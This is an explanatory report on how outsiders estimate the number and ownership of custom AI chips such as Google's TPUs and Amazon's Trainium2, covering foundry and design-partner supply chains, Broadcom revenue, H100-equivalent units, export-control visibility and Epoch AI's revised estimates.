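# Custom AI chips at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and what chip-sales oversight can see of them

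## How AI chips are made, sold and counted

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly enormous numbers of simultaneous multiplications and additions. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. The industry calls them merchant chips because Nvidia sells them to many buyers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta buy Nvidia's GPUs by the hundred thousand, but each also designs its own accelerators: Google the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon the Trainium, Microsoft the Maia and Meta the MTIA. These are custom chips, which a company designs mainly for its own data centers and orders from a manufacturer. The company then uses the chips itself or rents out time on them. The four companies, and Oracle in some counts, are the hyperscalers, the few firms that run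 data centers at the largest scale.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have their custom AI chips made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For nearly all of these chips, the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. A design partner, such as Broadcom or Marvell, usually turns each chip's design into a form the foundry can manufacture, and may also place the order.

Governments and researchers want to know how many AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones, chiefly to keep them out of China, and analysts use chip counts to judge which companies and countries can build the largest AI systems. Both the export rules and the counts developed around Nvidia's business of selling the chips it designs to other companies, whereas the company that designs a custom chip usually owns it too.

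### One GPU and one TPU

The B300 is a GPU that Nvidia sold in large numbers in 2025. Nvidia orders the processor from TSMC, which etches it onto silicon wafers. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and computing power, estimates that TSMC charges between $16,000 and $20,000 a wafer. Nvidia buys high-bandwidth memory from specialist suppliers, and TSMC then mounts the processor and memory on a shared base. Virtually all high-end accelerators go through this step, called CoWoS packaging, which begins roughly eight weeks before the finished chip goes on sale.

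Outsiders can follow this stage through figures published by TSMC and Nvidia. TSMC reports revenue for each generation of its manufacturing process but does not break it down by customer. Nvidia reports the value of its inventory, which was $21.4 billion in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of unsold finished goods. Because accountants value inventory at production cost, Epoch AI can estimate the number of chips by dividing the GPU portion by an estimated cost per chip.

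Nvidia often sells its GPUs to a server manufacturer, which builds them into servers and sells those to a company such as Microsoft. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers the chips, so the customer it records may not be the company that runs them. It partly makes up for this by telling investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest end customers. The top five accounted for slightly over 50% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's method notes.

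Nearly all advanced accelerators are packaged in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report), so most of them pass through customs to reach their owners. A customs entry gives a value, the countries involved and a broad product code. Taiwan's exports under code 84, which covers AI servers along with other machines, came to $238.63 billion in 2025, nearly double the year before, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Loose chips go under code 85. AEI, an American think tank, points out that chips inside finished devices enter the US as computers or phones, so trade statistics do not count them as chips.

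Export licences are another record of some chip sales. Nvidia needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, to sell chips to destinations under those controls. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, Nvidia obtained licences to sell its H200 GPU in China under a policy that requires applicants to show that the exports will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. By the end of January 2026, Nvidia had shipped none under those licences. Reuters reported that it had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025.

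A TPU starts out in much the same way. Google designs the overall architecture. Broadcom does the physical design and places the order with TSMC, as You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain for Epoch AI. So Broadcom pays TSMC, and Google pays Broadcom. The main public trace of that payment is Broadcom's revenue from AI products, a figure that lumps TPUs together with other customers' chips and with networking equipment. The TPU then passes through customs, Google installs it, and the paper trail ends. If Google rents time on it to a company such as Anthropic, money changes hands and the chip stays put. (Google has also begun to sell TPUs to outside clients, which puts a sale back into the chain.)

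| Step | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU for Google's own use | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry order | Nvidia pays TSMC | Broadcom pays TSMC | TSMC's revenue by process, all customers together |
| Design partner's bill | No such step | Google pays Broadcom | Broadcom's AI revenue |
| Unsold stock | Nvidia holds it | Nothing outsiders can use | Nvidia's balance sheet |
| Sale to the owner | Server manufacturer or cloud company pays Nvidia | No such step | Nvidia's revenue and its remarks on customers |
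| Customs entry | Yes, often as part of a server | Yes, often as part of a server | Product code, value, countries |
| Export licence | For some destinations | For some destinations, with no buyer to name | Licence file at BIS |

Chips are harder to count when their designer doesn't sell them. Nvidia designs its chips and reports the revenue from selling them, and it has also disclosed shipment totals for its two recent GPU generations, Hopper and Blackwell. For Google's TPU, analysts have to start from a supplier's accounts. They also have no inventory figure, because outside partners manufacture the chips and Google's balance sheet shows little about them. Amazon's Trainium is even harder to count, because Amazon does much of the design work in-house at its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, and its partners reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU. You et al. therefore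 work mainly from estimates of the large data centers where Trainium chips run.

Ownership, on the other hand, is easier to determine. Epoch AI assigns every TPU and every Trainium to the company that designed it. For Nvidia's GPUs, it has to reconcile analysts' estimates, the hyperscalers' capital spending and Nvidia's own remarks, and it still lacks a full breakdown of who owns roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power. There are also fewer points at which a custom chip can be diverted. Most GPUs smuggled into China appear to have gone through server manufacturers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, while a TPU that Google orders for itself never goes on the market where such firms buy.

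### Counting in H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a bare count of chips can mislead. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, 何 reports, but only about 10% of the computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

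An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely. Amazon's Trainium2 reaches about 66% of the H100's peak speed, so one H100e corresponds to about 1.5 Trainium2 chips, and a million Trainium2s equal roughly 670,000 H100e. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

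Estimates of computing power based on revenue or customs values will greatly undercount custom chips unless they correct for who made the chip. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000. The gap is partly due to Nvidia's profit margin, which Amazon doesn't pay on its own chips. At those prices, a billion dollars buys at most 50,000 H100s or about 250,000 Trainium2s, and the Trainium2s have more than three times the total peak speed.

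H100e compares chips by their specifications on paper, but two chips with the same peak speed can perform quite differently depending on their memory, their connections to other chips and the software. SemiAnalysis estimates that TPUs sustain roughly 90% of their peak on the dominant type of AI model, against 70 to 80% for GPUs. Comparisons over time are also less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e is still the most practical unit available for totals across many chips. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the operation.

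### Law, official reports and public estimates

A chip can be "visible" in three senses. The law covers a chip when some rule applies to it, whether or not anyone ever files a form. A company reports a chip when it sends a government an official record of it, such as a customs entry, a licence application or, for certain orders, a foundry's report to BIS. The public can estimate a stock of chips when there is enough published material to work out roughly how many exist. A chip can be visible in one sense but not the others. US export rules cover a TPU as much as a GPU of the same speed, but they require a licence only for certain destinations. A TPU in Ohio can therefore be subject to the rules and absent from every licence file, while Broadcom's investors can make a reasonable estimate of how many like it exist.

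A licence file gives the exact number of chips in the shipments it lists, but it can't be used to count any others. Public estimates cover far more chips but are much less precise. In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Its researchers trust their Nvidia figures most and their Trainium figures least.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as the property of the cloud company. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A regulator who wanted to know which companies are training the most powerful models would therefore need a list of users, since a list of owners mostly names cloud companies that rent out chips. Published customs statistics are less useful for this purpose than either list, because they give totals by product and country,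 without company names.

Location is hard to determine for both custom and merchant chips, and it is where the two differ least in visibility. Epoch AI's ownership estimates don't include it, and the hyperscalers build data centers in many countries. One way to fill part of the gap is to track large sites individually. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had tracked more than 60 of them by July 2026, with about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That share is approximate because the count includes unfinished sites as well as operating ones.

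The other method uses customs records. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an explorer that estimates each country's share of AI computing power from trade and production data. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of this computing power has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. In the first half of 2026 the US share was 78%. These shares are for whole countries, and customs records are unreliable when declarations are false. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e of computing power was smuggled into China through 2025, in chips the law covered throughout.

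### How much the hyperscalers own

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the amount sold, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held the most because of its TPUs. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but not Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA. Including those two would raise the five companies' share slightly, while including the smaller Chinese chipmakers would lower it.

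The ownership figures stop there, and the stock has grown quickly since. Quarterly additions have increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). TPU shipments doubled within a single quarter of 2026, which contributed to this growth.

Forecasters agree that custom chips are growing faster than GPUs but disagree about how fast. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, expected servers with custom chips (ASICs) to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, and servers with GPUs 69.7%. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) repeats the 27.8% and adds growth rates for the year of 44.6% for custom chips and 16.1% for GPUs, without naming the forecaster. DIGITIMES Research, another Taiwanese firm, predicted growth of 64.2% for custom chips and 43.8% for GPUs, according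 to Lee and Kuo.

The two sets of growth rates give similar 2026 shares for custom chips. If the TrendForce shares and the growth rates in Tom's Hardware describe the same servers, custom chips had about 24% of the two groups' combined shipments in 2025 and would reach about 28% in 2026. With DIGITIMES's growth rates and the same starting point, they would reach about 27%. These are shares of the servers shipped in one year, regardless of each server's computing power, so they can't be compared with Epoch AI's 71%, which is a share of accumulated computing power and includes all the Nvidia GPUs that the hyperscalers have bought.

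## Google's TPU: counted through Broadcom's revenue

Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys or runs, so Epoch AI estimates the stock from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom provides its AI revenue and the rough percentage of it that came from custom accelerators. Epoch AI then estimates how much of that came from Google, what each generation of TPU cost, and which generations Google was buying at the time.

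### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Broadcom (2025) reported revenue of $63.9 billion for the fiscal year ended November 2, 2025, of which $36.9 billion came from semiconductors and the rest from software. Its results release gives growth rates for AI chips but no customer breakdown or chip counts. The AI total comes from Broadcom's call with investors, where the chief executive, Hock Tan, put AI revenue at $20 billion, up 65% on the year before.

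That $20 billion includes networking equipment as well as custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs. On earnings calls, Broadcom's managers have put XPUs at roughly 65 to 70% of AI revenue. They gave 65% for the third quarter of fiscal 2025, and Epoch AI assumes the share was similar over the whole year, which implies about $13 billion in XPU revenue.

Google's part of the XPU revenue is harder to establish, because Broadcom does not disclose it. It can be estimated for 2024, when Broadcom's two main XPU customers were Google and Meta, because Meta disclosed that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Meta did so only because Tan sits on its board. Subtracting Meta's spending from $8 to $8.5 billion of XPU revenue leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. Some of Meta's money may have gone on other products, in which case Google's part was larger. TechNode's *Google partners with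 MediaTek for next-gen TPU, shifting orders from Broadcom* (2025) cites an estimate by the market research firm Omdia that Google spent between $6 billion and $9 billion on developing and manufacturing TPUs in 2024. Epoch AI's figure is in the middle of that range.

For 2025, Epoch AI uses estimates that put Google at about 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue:

$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.90 ≈ $11.7 billion

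The researchers check this estimate in two ways. Google's capital expenditure rose by about 75%, from $52 billion in 2024 to between $91 billion and $93 billion in 2025, and if its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it reached $12 to $13 billion. Other analysts' models of Broadcom give $11 to $13 billion. The agreement is reassuring, but the three estimates aren't independent. The analysts rely on the same Broadcom calls, and the capital expenditure method assumes that TPUs took a constant share of Google's budget in a year when it grew so much. Still, $12 billion looks like a reasonable central figure.

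### What Google pays for a TPU

Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates it by adding up the costs of the processor, the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's packaging, and a remainder for power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing. The processor cost depends on what TSMC charges for a wafer, how many processors fit on it and how many of those work. Fewer large processors fit on a wafer, and a smaller share of them work.

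Broadcom then adds its profit. Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after production costs, so the price is the cost divided by one minus the margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500.

Epoch AI allows for a Broadcom margin between 50 and 65%, with 60% as its rough central guess. The evidence is mostly hints from earnings calls. Early in 2024 Tan suggested that custom chips could earn margins close to the company's overall figure, then around 75%. During 2025 Broadcom's managers consistently said that custom chips earned lower margins than the company average, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that the margin had fallen to 45 or 50%. Across Epoch's range, a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell to Google for between $10,000 and about $14,300, so a fixed budget would buy 43% more chips at a 50%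 margin than at 65%.

The table gives Epoch AI's cost and price figures for five TPU generations. Generations ending in "e" are cheaper chips, mainly for inference (running trained models). The v5p and v7 have more memory and suit training better. The H100e ratios come from the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. The last two columns divide $12 billion by the median price and convert the result to H100e.

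| Generation | Google's preview | Cost to make | Median price to Google | H100e per chip | Chips for $12 billion | H100e for $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | May 2022 | $1,100–1,500 | $3,400 | 0.14 | 3.5 million | 0.5 million |
| v5e | August 2023 | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 0.20 | 4.4 million | 0.9 million |
| v5p | December 2023 | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.46 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
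| v6e | October 2024 | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 0.93 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| v7 | November 2025 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

One semiconductor research firm's price estimates are close to Epoch AI's for the v5e, v5p and v6e but differ for the v7, the newest and most powerful chip, whose price is the most disputed. The firm put the v7 at $8,000, while The Information, a technology news site, reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000.

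### Chips and computing power from the same $12 billion

If Google had spent all of its $12 billion on v6e chips, it would have received about 2.9 million of them. If it had bought only v7s, it would have received about 1 million. The chip count therefore varies almost threefold with the mix, which neither company publishes. Computing power varies much less, from about 2.7 million H100e with only v6es to 2.3 million with only v7s, because a v7 costs about 2.9 times as much as a v6e and has about 2.5 times its peak speed. Google pays roughly $4,400 per H100e for a v6e and $5,200 for a v7. At the disputed price of $8,000 per v7, $12 billion of v7s would come to 3.5 million H100e, which widens the gap in computing power but still leaves it far smaller than the gap in chip counts.

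Outsiders can therefore pin down computing power better than chip counts when the only question is whether Google bought v6e or v7 chips. This doesn't hold for the fifth generation, because the same money spent on v5e or v5p chips would have bought only about 0.9 million H100e, a third of what it bought in v6e chips. Anyone estimating Google's computing power needs to know quite precisely when Google stopped buying the fifth generation.

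In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its estimated mix of TPU generations and narrowed the range of margins. In the new version, Google switches to new generations faster, with the v5e gone by the end of 2024 and the v6e dominant by the first quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI's change log, the revision raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but the number of chips by only about 5% and the total cost by less than 3%. The price of a v6e lies between those of a v5e and a v5p, so moving money from the fifth generation to the v6e barely changes the number of chips but triples the computing power per dollar.

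The quarterly estimates show the same pattern over time. In Epoch AI's January 2026 table, Google received about 2.2 million TPUs in 2024, with a combined computing power of about 0.73 million H100e. From January 1 to November 2, 2025, it received about 2.35 million TPUs, with a combined computing power of about 2.17 million H100e. Google received TPUs at a somewhat faster pace in 2025, but those ten months of deliveries had about three times the computing power of all the 2024 deliveries. A registry that recorded only the number of chips would not have shown most of the growth in computing power.

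To determine which TPU generation Google was buying, Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU specialists and analysts. It understands TPU production to follow a "one chip at a time" pattern, in which manufacturing switches quickly from an old model to its successor, whereas Nvidia's and AMD's generations overlap for several quarters. A cheaper inference chip and a larger training chip can be in production at the same time, but generations within each class overlap little. Google's product announcements only loosely date the switches, because volume production tends to begin before or around the time of the preview. For the v5e, it began several months before the August 2023 preview.

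Epoch AI combines these uncertain inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each of many runs draws a random value for revenue, the mix, production costs, margins and the other inputs, each from the range the researchers consider plausible, and calculates the resulting number of chips. Epoch AI takes the median of the results as its estimate and the range containing the middle 90% as its confidence interval.

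For the third quarter of 2025, this gives 729,000 v6e chips (interval 563,000 to 921,000) and 51,000 v7s (interval 24,000 to 78,000). The v7 range is proportionally much wider because the chip was just entering production, and a small error in its assumed share of spending changes the count a lot.

### Nvidia's stated totals as a check

Epoch AI also estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing revenue by price, as it does for the TPU, but it needs fewer guesses. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware separately from networking, and often tells investors roughly what share of sales each generation accounts for. News reports and analysts' estimates give prices for most of its GPUs.

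They can also compare the result with Nvidia's stated shipments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low. Rounding in Huang's figure can't explain the Blackwell gap, since 2.54 million packages would contain about 5 million pieces of silicon, well short of 6 million. Epoch AI has not resolved the difference, but suggests that the Blackwell prices it used may be too high, that cheaper versions of the chip may have sold better than it assumed, or that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

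The Hopper estimate's close match with Nvidia's stated total is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. Epoch AI explains in its change log that in January 2026 its researchers found a bug that had made their Nvidia model use higher prices than they intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's total, so they raised their price assumptions slightly, which almost cancelled out the correction. Because Nvidia's total helped to set the estimate, it isn't a fully independent test of it. Having a published total is still a strength of the Nvidia numbers, because it lets the researchers correct their mistakes.

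Google has never given a comparable total for the TPU. The 15% error was for Nvidia, whose revenue, prices and product mix are all partly public. For the TPU, Epoch AI has to strip networking out of Broadcom's revenue using a rounded percentage, guess Google's share and infer the price from cost. The errors could offset each other, but the typical error is probably no smaller than for Nvidia, and only Google and its suppliers can measure it. After Amazon published a total for one of its chips in 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate sharply.

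### Google's holdings at the end of 2025

Google, the largest owner of AI computing power, had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, with a confidence interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Most of the rest came from Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. One industry analyst says Google bought Nvidia GPUs because it could not get enough TPUs to fill its data centers. The other four hyperscalers got most of their computing power from Nvidia.

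The TPU figure can be roughly rebuilt from the quarterly estimates. Epoch AI's table shows deliveries of about 0.94 million H100e from late 2022 to the end of 2024, and about 1.86 million in the first three quarters of 2025. The table stops in early November, at the end of Broadcom's fiscal year. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart in the same unit, puts Google at 976,000 H100e for the whole fourth quarter. The sum is about 3.8 million, which fits "almost 4 million".

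About three quarters of that computing power arrived in 2025, so the total is less sensitive to what happened earlier. For example, Epoch AI does not model the retirement of old chips, but TPUs delivered before 2024 make up less than 6% of the computing power, so the total would change little even if Google had scrapped all of them. The v6e alone provided about two thirds of the TPU computing power that Google had received by early November 2025, and outside estimates of its price agree well. The total could be badly wrong mainly if there are errors in Broadcom's revenue split, the margin, or the date of the changeover to the v6e.

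The published interval probably understates these risks. It runs about 18% either side of its center, while the January 2026 revision moved the estimate by 36%. A simulation reflects only the uncertainty that researchers put into it. If they all believe that Google switched generations in one quarter and it switched two quarters later, the true figure may lie outside the interval. The revision used better information, so another shift of that size is less likely, but a safe range for Google's TPUs is probably wider than 3.1 to 4.5 million.

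### Delivered chips and running chips

Epoch AI counts delivered TPUs and acknowledges that its model can't capture the lag before Google starts running them. The lag has a large effect because deliveries grew so fast. If installation takes one quarter, none of the 976,000 H100e delivered in the fourth quarter of 2025 was running at the end of the year, and about 2.8 million H100e of TPUs were in operation. If it takes two quarters, about 2 million were, just over half of what Google owned.

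Estimating how much Google could train at the end of 2025 requires the lower numbers, while estimating what it holds, or what it will be able to run by mid-2026, requires the higher one. An official record based on sales or deliveries would have the same gap unless it recorded installation separately.

There is also a lag before the sale. TSMC typically finishes the silicon about ten weeks earlier, so at any time some unsold TPUs are finished wafers, half-packaged chips or boxes at a supplier. Without an inventory figure like Nvidia's, analysts have to estimate this stock from Broadcom's forecast of its next quarter's revenue.

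### More customers at Broadcom

Google's share was easiest to estimate when Broadcom had two main XPU customers. By early 2026 it had six, including Google and the AI company Anthropic, according to Barchart's *5 must-read analyst questions from Broadcom's Q4 earnings call*. The bank HSBC expected Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to be 78% in 2026. The estimated chip count is proportional to this share. If Google's share in 2025 had been 78% instead of 90%, its spending would have been about $10.1 billion, and the estimates of chips and computing power for that year would be 13% lower.

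Epoch AI has already had to revise its assumptions for 2026. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue for its second fiscal quarter, which began in February, and expected networking to make up about 40% of it. Epoch AI assumed that Google accounted for 85% of the remaining $6.4 billion, or about $5.5 billion. That puts Google's TPUs at 51% of Broadcom's AI revenue, down from 58.5% in the 2025 calculation. Using the 2025 percentages would have overstated TPU spending by about 15%.

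The researchers estimated from that forecast that Google's program received about 441,000 TPUs in the first calendar quarter of 2026, with an interval from 261,000 to 628,000. They estimated 131,000 for the v6e, but the interval ran from 29,000 to 229,000 because production was switching to the v7 and the timing was uncertain.

Anthropic has ordered TPUs directly from Broadcom, so Broadcom's TPU revenue no longer comes only from Google. This makes an estimate of total TPUs based on that revenue less useful for working out who owns the chips.

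### MediaTek and the eighth generation

All the calculations so far assume that Google's payments for TPUs go through Broadcom. That was true through the v7. In March 2025, TechNode relayed a report by The Information that Google was working with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, on a TPU due to enter production at TSMC in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reports that MediaTek became a design partner for the eighth generation in December 2025.

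Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* introduced two chips in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* describes the 8t as a joint design with Broadcom and reports that MediaTek is taking the lead on the 8i. If so, much of Google's spending on the 8i will appear in MediaTek's accounts. An analyst who looked only at Broadcom's revenue would undercount Google's TPUs and underestimate the share built for inference.

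The price model needs changing too. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) explains that Broadcom sells Google a complete service, but that Google now divides the work on some TPUs among suppliers to avoid a markup of 15 to 20%. Each dollar Google spends through MediaTek should therefore buy more chips than Epoch AI's cost and margin figures for Broadcom suggest.

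Counting only Broadcom's chips probably misses a modest share of 2026 TPUs. Counterpoint Research forecasts that MediaTek will ship nearly 5 million custom AI server chips in 2028, more than ten times as many as in 2026, which implies fewer than 500,000 in 2026. Some analysts expected Google's program to produce over 4 million TPUs in 2026. Even if all of MediaTek's chips are TPUs, they would be about an eighth of that total. Counterpoint expects MediaTek to account for 26% of all custom AI server chips by 2028.

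In an April 2026 securities filing, Broadcom committed to designing and supplying future TPU generations through 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Outsiders will therefore still be able to use Broadcom's revenue to estimate a minimum for TPU production, provided they can separate the TPUs from the chips it makes for other customers. To estimate the total, they will also have to work out how much of MediaTek's revenue comes from Google.

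## Amazon's Trainium: an estimate checked against a disclosure

Amazon, unlike Google, has published a total for one of its custom chips, Trainium2, which it launched in late 2024 and installed in large numbers through 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a point estimate of 2.5 million (You et al., 2026). A month later, on February 5, Amazon (2026) listed "1.4 million chips landed" for Trainium2 among the highlights of its quarterly results.

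The point estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, which was well below the bottom of the estimated range. The difference of 1.1 million chips amounts to about 730,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates about as much computing power, 710,000 H100e, for all the Ascend AI chips that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produced in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI now relies on Amazon's number and gives the size of the original error in its revised method notes.

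### Why revenue is a poor guide to Trainium

Amazon has no equivalent of Google's bill from Broadcom, because its subsidiary Annapurna Labs does much of the design work. The outside firms Marvell and Alchip also help, but they earn little from it. Estimating the number of Trainium chips from their revenue would require knowing which part of each chip's cost passed through their books and what margin they added.

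Amazon's accounts don't help much in checking estimates of Trainium numbers, because the chips are a small part of what the company buys. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $4,000 a chip, 1.4 million Trainium2s cost $5.6 billion over two years, while Amazon spent $131.8 billion on property and equipment in 2025 alone. Epoch AI points out that a large minority of this spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. The 1.1 million extra chips in the January estimate would have cost $4.4 billion, about 3% of the 2025 total, so nobody could have caught the mistake by comparing the estimate with Amazon's spending. By comparison, Google's TPUs cost $12 billion, about 13% of its capital expenditure that year.

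Amazon also rents out Trainium chips, but it reports the revenue together with that from Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Epoch AI therefore had to count the chips in the data centers where they run.

### Two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi

Most of the Trainium2s that outsiders can locate are in Project Rainier, a group of data centers Amazon built for Anthropic. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reported in October 2025 that Rainier had started up with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and that Amazon expected Anthropic to be using more than a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI tracks two Rainier campuses, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi.

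An analyst can use satellite images of a campus's buildings and cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site can use. Dividing that by the power each chip needs, including its share of networking and cooling, gives the number of chips. A 500-megawatt campus would hold 500,000 chips at one kilowatt each, but only 400,000 at 1.25 kilowatts.

Images show much less about which chips are inside. SemiAnalysis, which also counts data centers building by building from satellite images, describes Amazon's AI buildings as identical to the air-cooled ones Amazon was building for its ordinary cloud business five years earlier. A hall of Trainium2s therefore looks much like a hall of ordinary servers in them. Amazon has confirmed the chip type only for New Carlisle, and Epoch AI assumes that Madison uses the same chips.

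In its revised notes, Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had about 714,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 500,000 to 1 million. Those limits come from Amazon's statements that it had nearly 500,000 chips by October and planned to have a million by the end of the year. The estimate for Madison is about 320,000, with an interval from 190,000 to 540,000. Amazon has made no similar statement about Madison, so Epoch uses its general rule for data centers, that the true number lies within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate 80% of the time. For a 90% interval, the factor is about 1.7, which makes the top of Madison's range nearly three times the bottom, compared with twice for New Carlisle.

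### How two campuses became 2.5 million chips

The January estimate started from 1.3 million Trainium2s at the two campuses, about a million of them in New Carlisle. You and colleagues then assumed that these were about half of all the Trainium2s Amazon had deployed, which gave 2.5 million.

Both the chip count and the assumed share were off. If the revised counts are right, the campuses held about 1.03 million chips, so the first count was too high by a factor of 1.26. Those chips are 74% of Amazon's 1.4 million. The researchers had assumed about 52%, which inflated the total by a further factor of 1.42. Together, the two errors made the total too high by a factor of 1.8, with the assumed share contributing more.

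The campus count may have been too high partly because the researchers applied Amazon's figure of a million chips to New Carlisle alone, while Data Centre Magazine reported it as the total Anthropic would be using. The researchers acknowledged on January 7 that nobody had confirmed a million working chips in New Carlisle, but argued that Amazon had very likely acquired them already, since it has to buy chips some time before installing them.

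The evidence suggested that Rainier had more than half of the Trainium2 chips. Amazon reported that its revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150% from the second to the third quarter of 2025, just as Rainier was coming online. Growth of 150% multiplies revenue by 2.5, so 60% of the third quarter's revenue was new. If all of the growth came from Rainier, it had at least 60% of the rented chips, and 1.3 million chips there would imply a total of at most 2.2 million, before adding any that Amazon kept for its own services. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and that its needs were materially larger than Amazon's own.

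After Amazon's announcement, Epoch AI redid the estimate from the same evidence, using ranges instead of a single guess. It assumed that Rainier held 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, because SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's capacity in early 2025, mostly before the two campuses opened, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. It also assumed that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all Trainium2s, which the researchers call a rough guess. Dividing the campus count by both shares gave 1.9 million Trainium2s in total, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is just inside that interval, but the central estimate was still about a third too high, even with better inputs.

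In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips. That is at least 70% of 1.4 million, which supports the assumption about Anthropic's share of the fleet if the fleet had grown little since February. The announcement fits less well with the campus counts. If the 1.03 million chips at the two campuses were 70 to 85% of what Anthropic used, it would have had 1.2 to 1.5 million, and the top of that range is more than Amazon had in total. Anthropic may have cautiously described 1.2 million as "over one million", or the campuses may have held fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks.

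Epoch AI's own figures lend some support to the second explanation. Its revised timeline has Amazon receiving about 300,000 Trainium2s in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, a total of 750,000. Epoch AI also estimates that the two campuses had 750,000 by then, which would leave none for Anthropic's older capacity or for Amazon itself. Either deliveries came earlier than Epoch AI assumes or its campus count is still too high.

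### The packaging forecast

The other substitute for revenue was TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging. An analyst who knows how many wafers TSMC can package and how it divides them among customers can estimate how many chips each customer will get. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used this method to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s and about 180,000 of the newer Trainium3s that year. If Amazon used the Trainium3 wafers for Trainium2 instead, it would get about 1.4 million Trainium2s.

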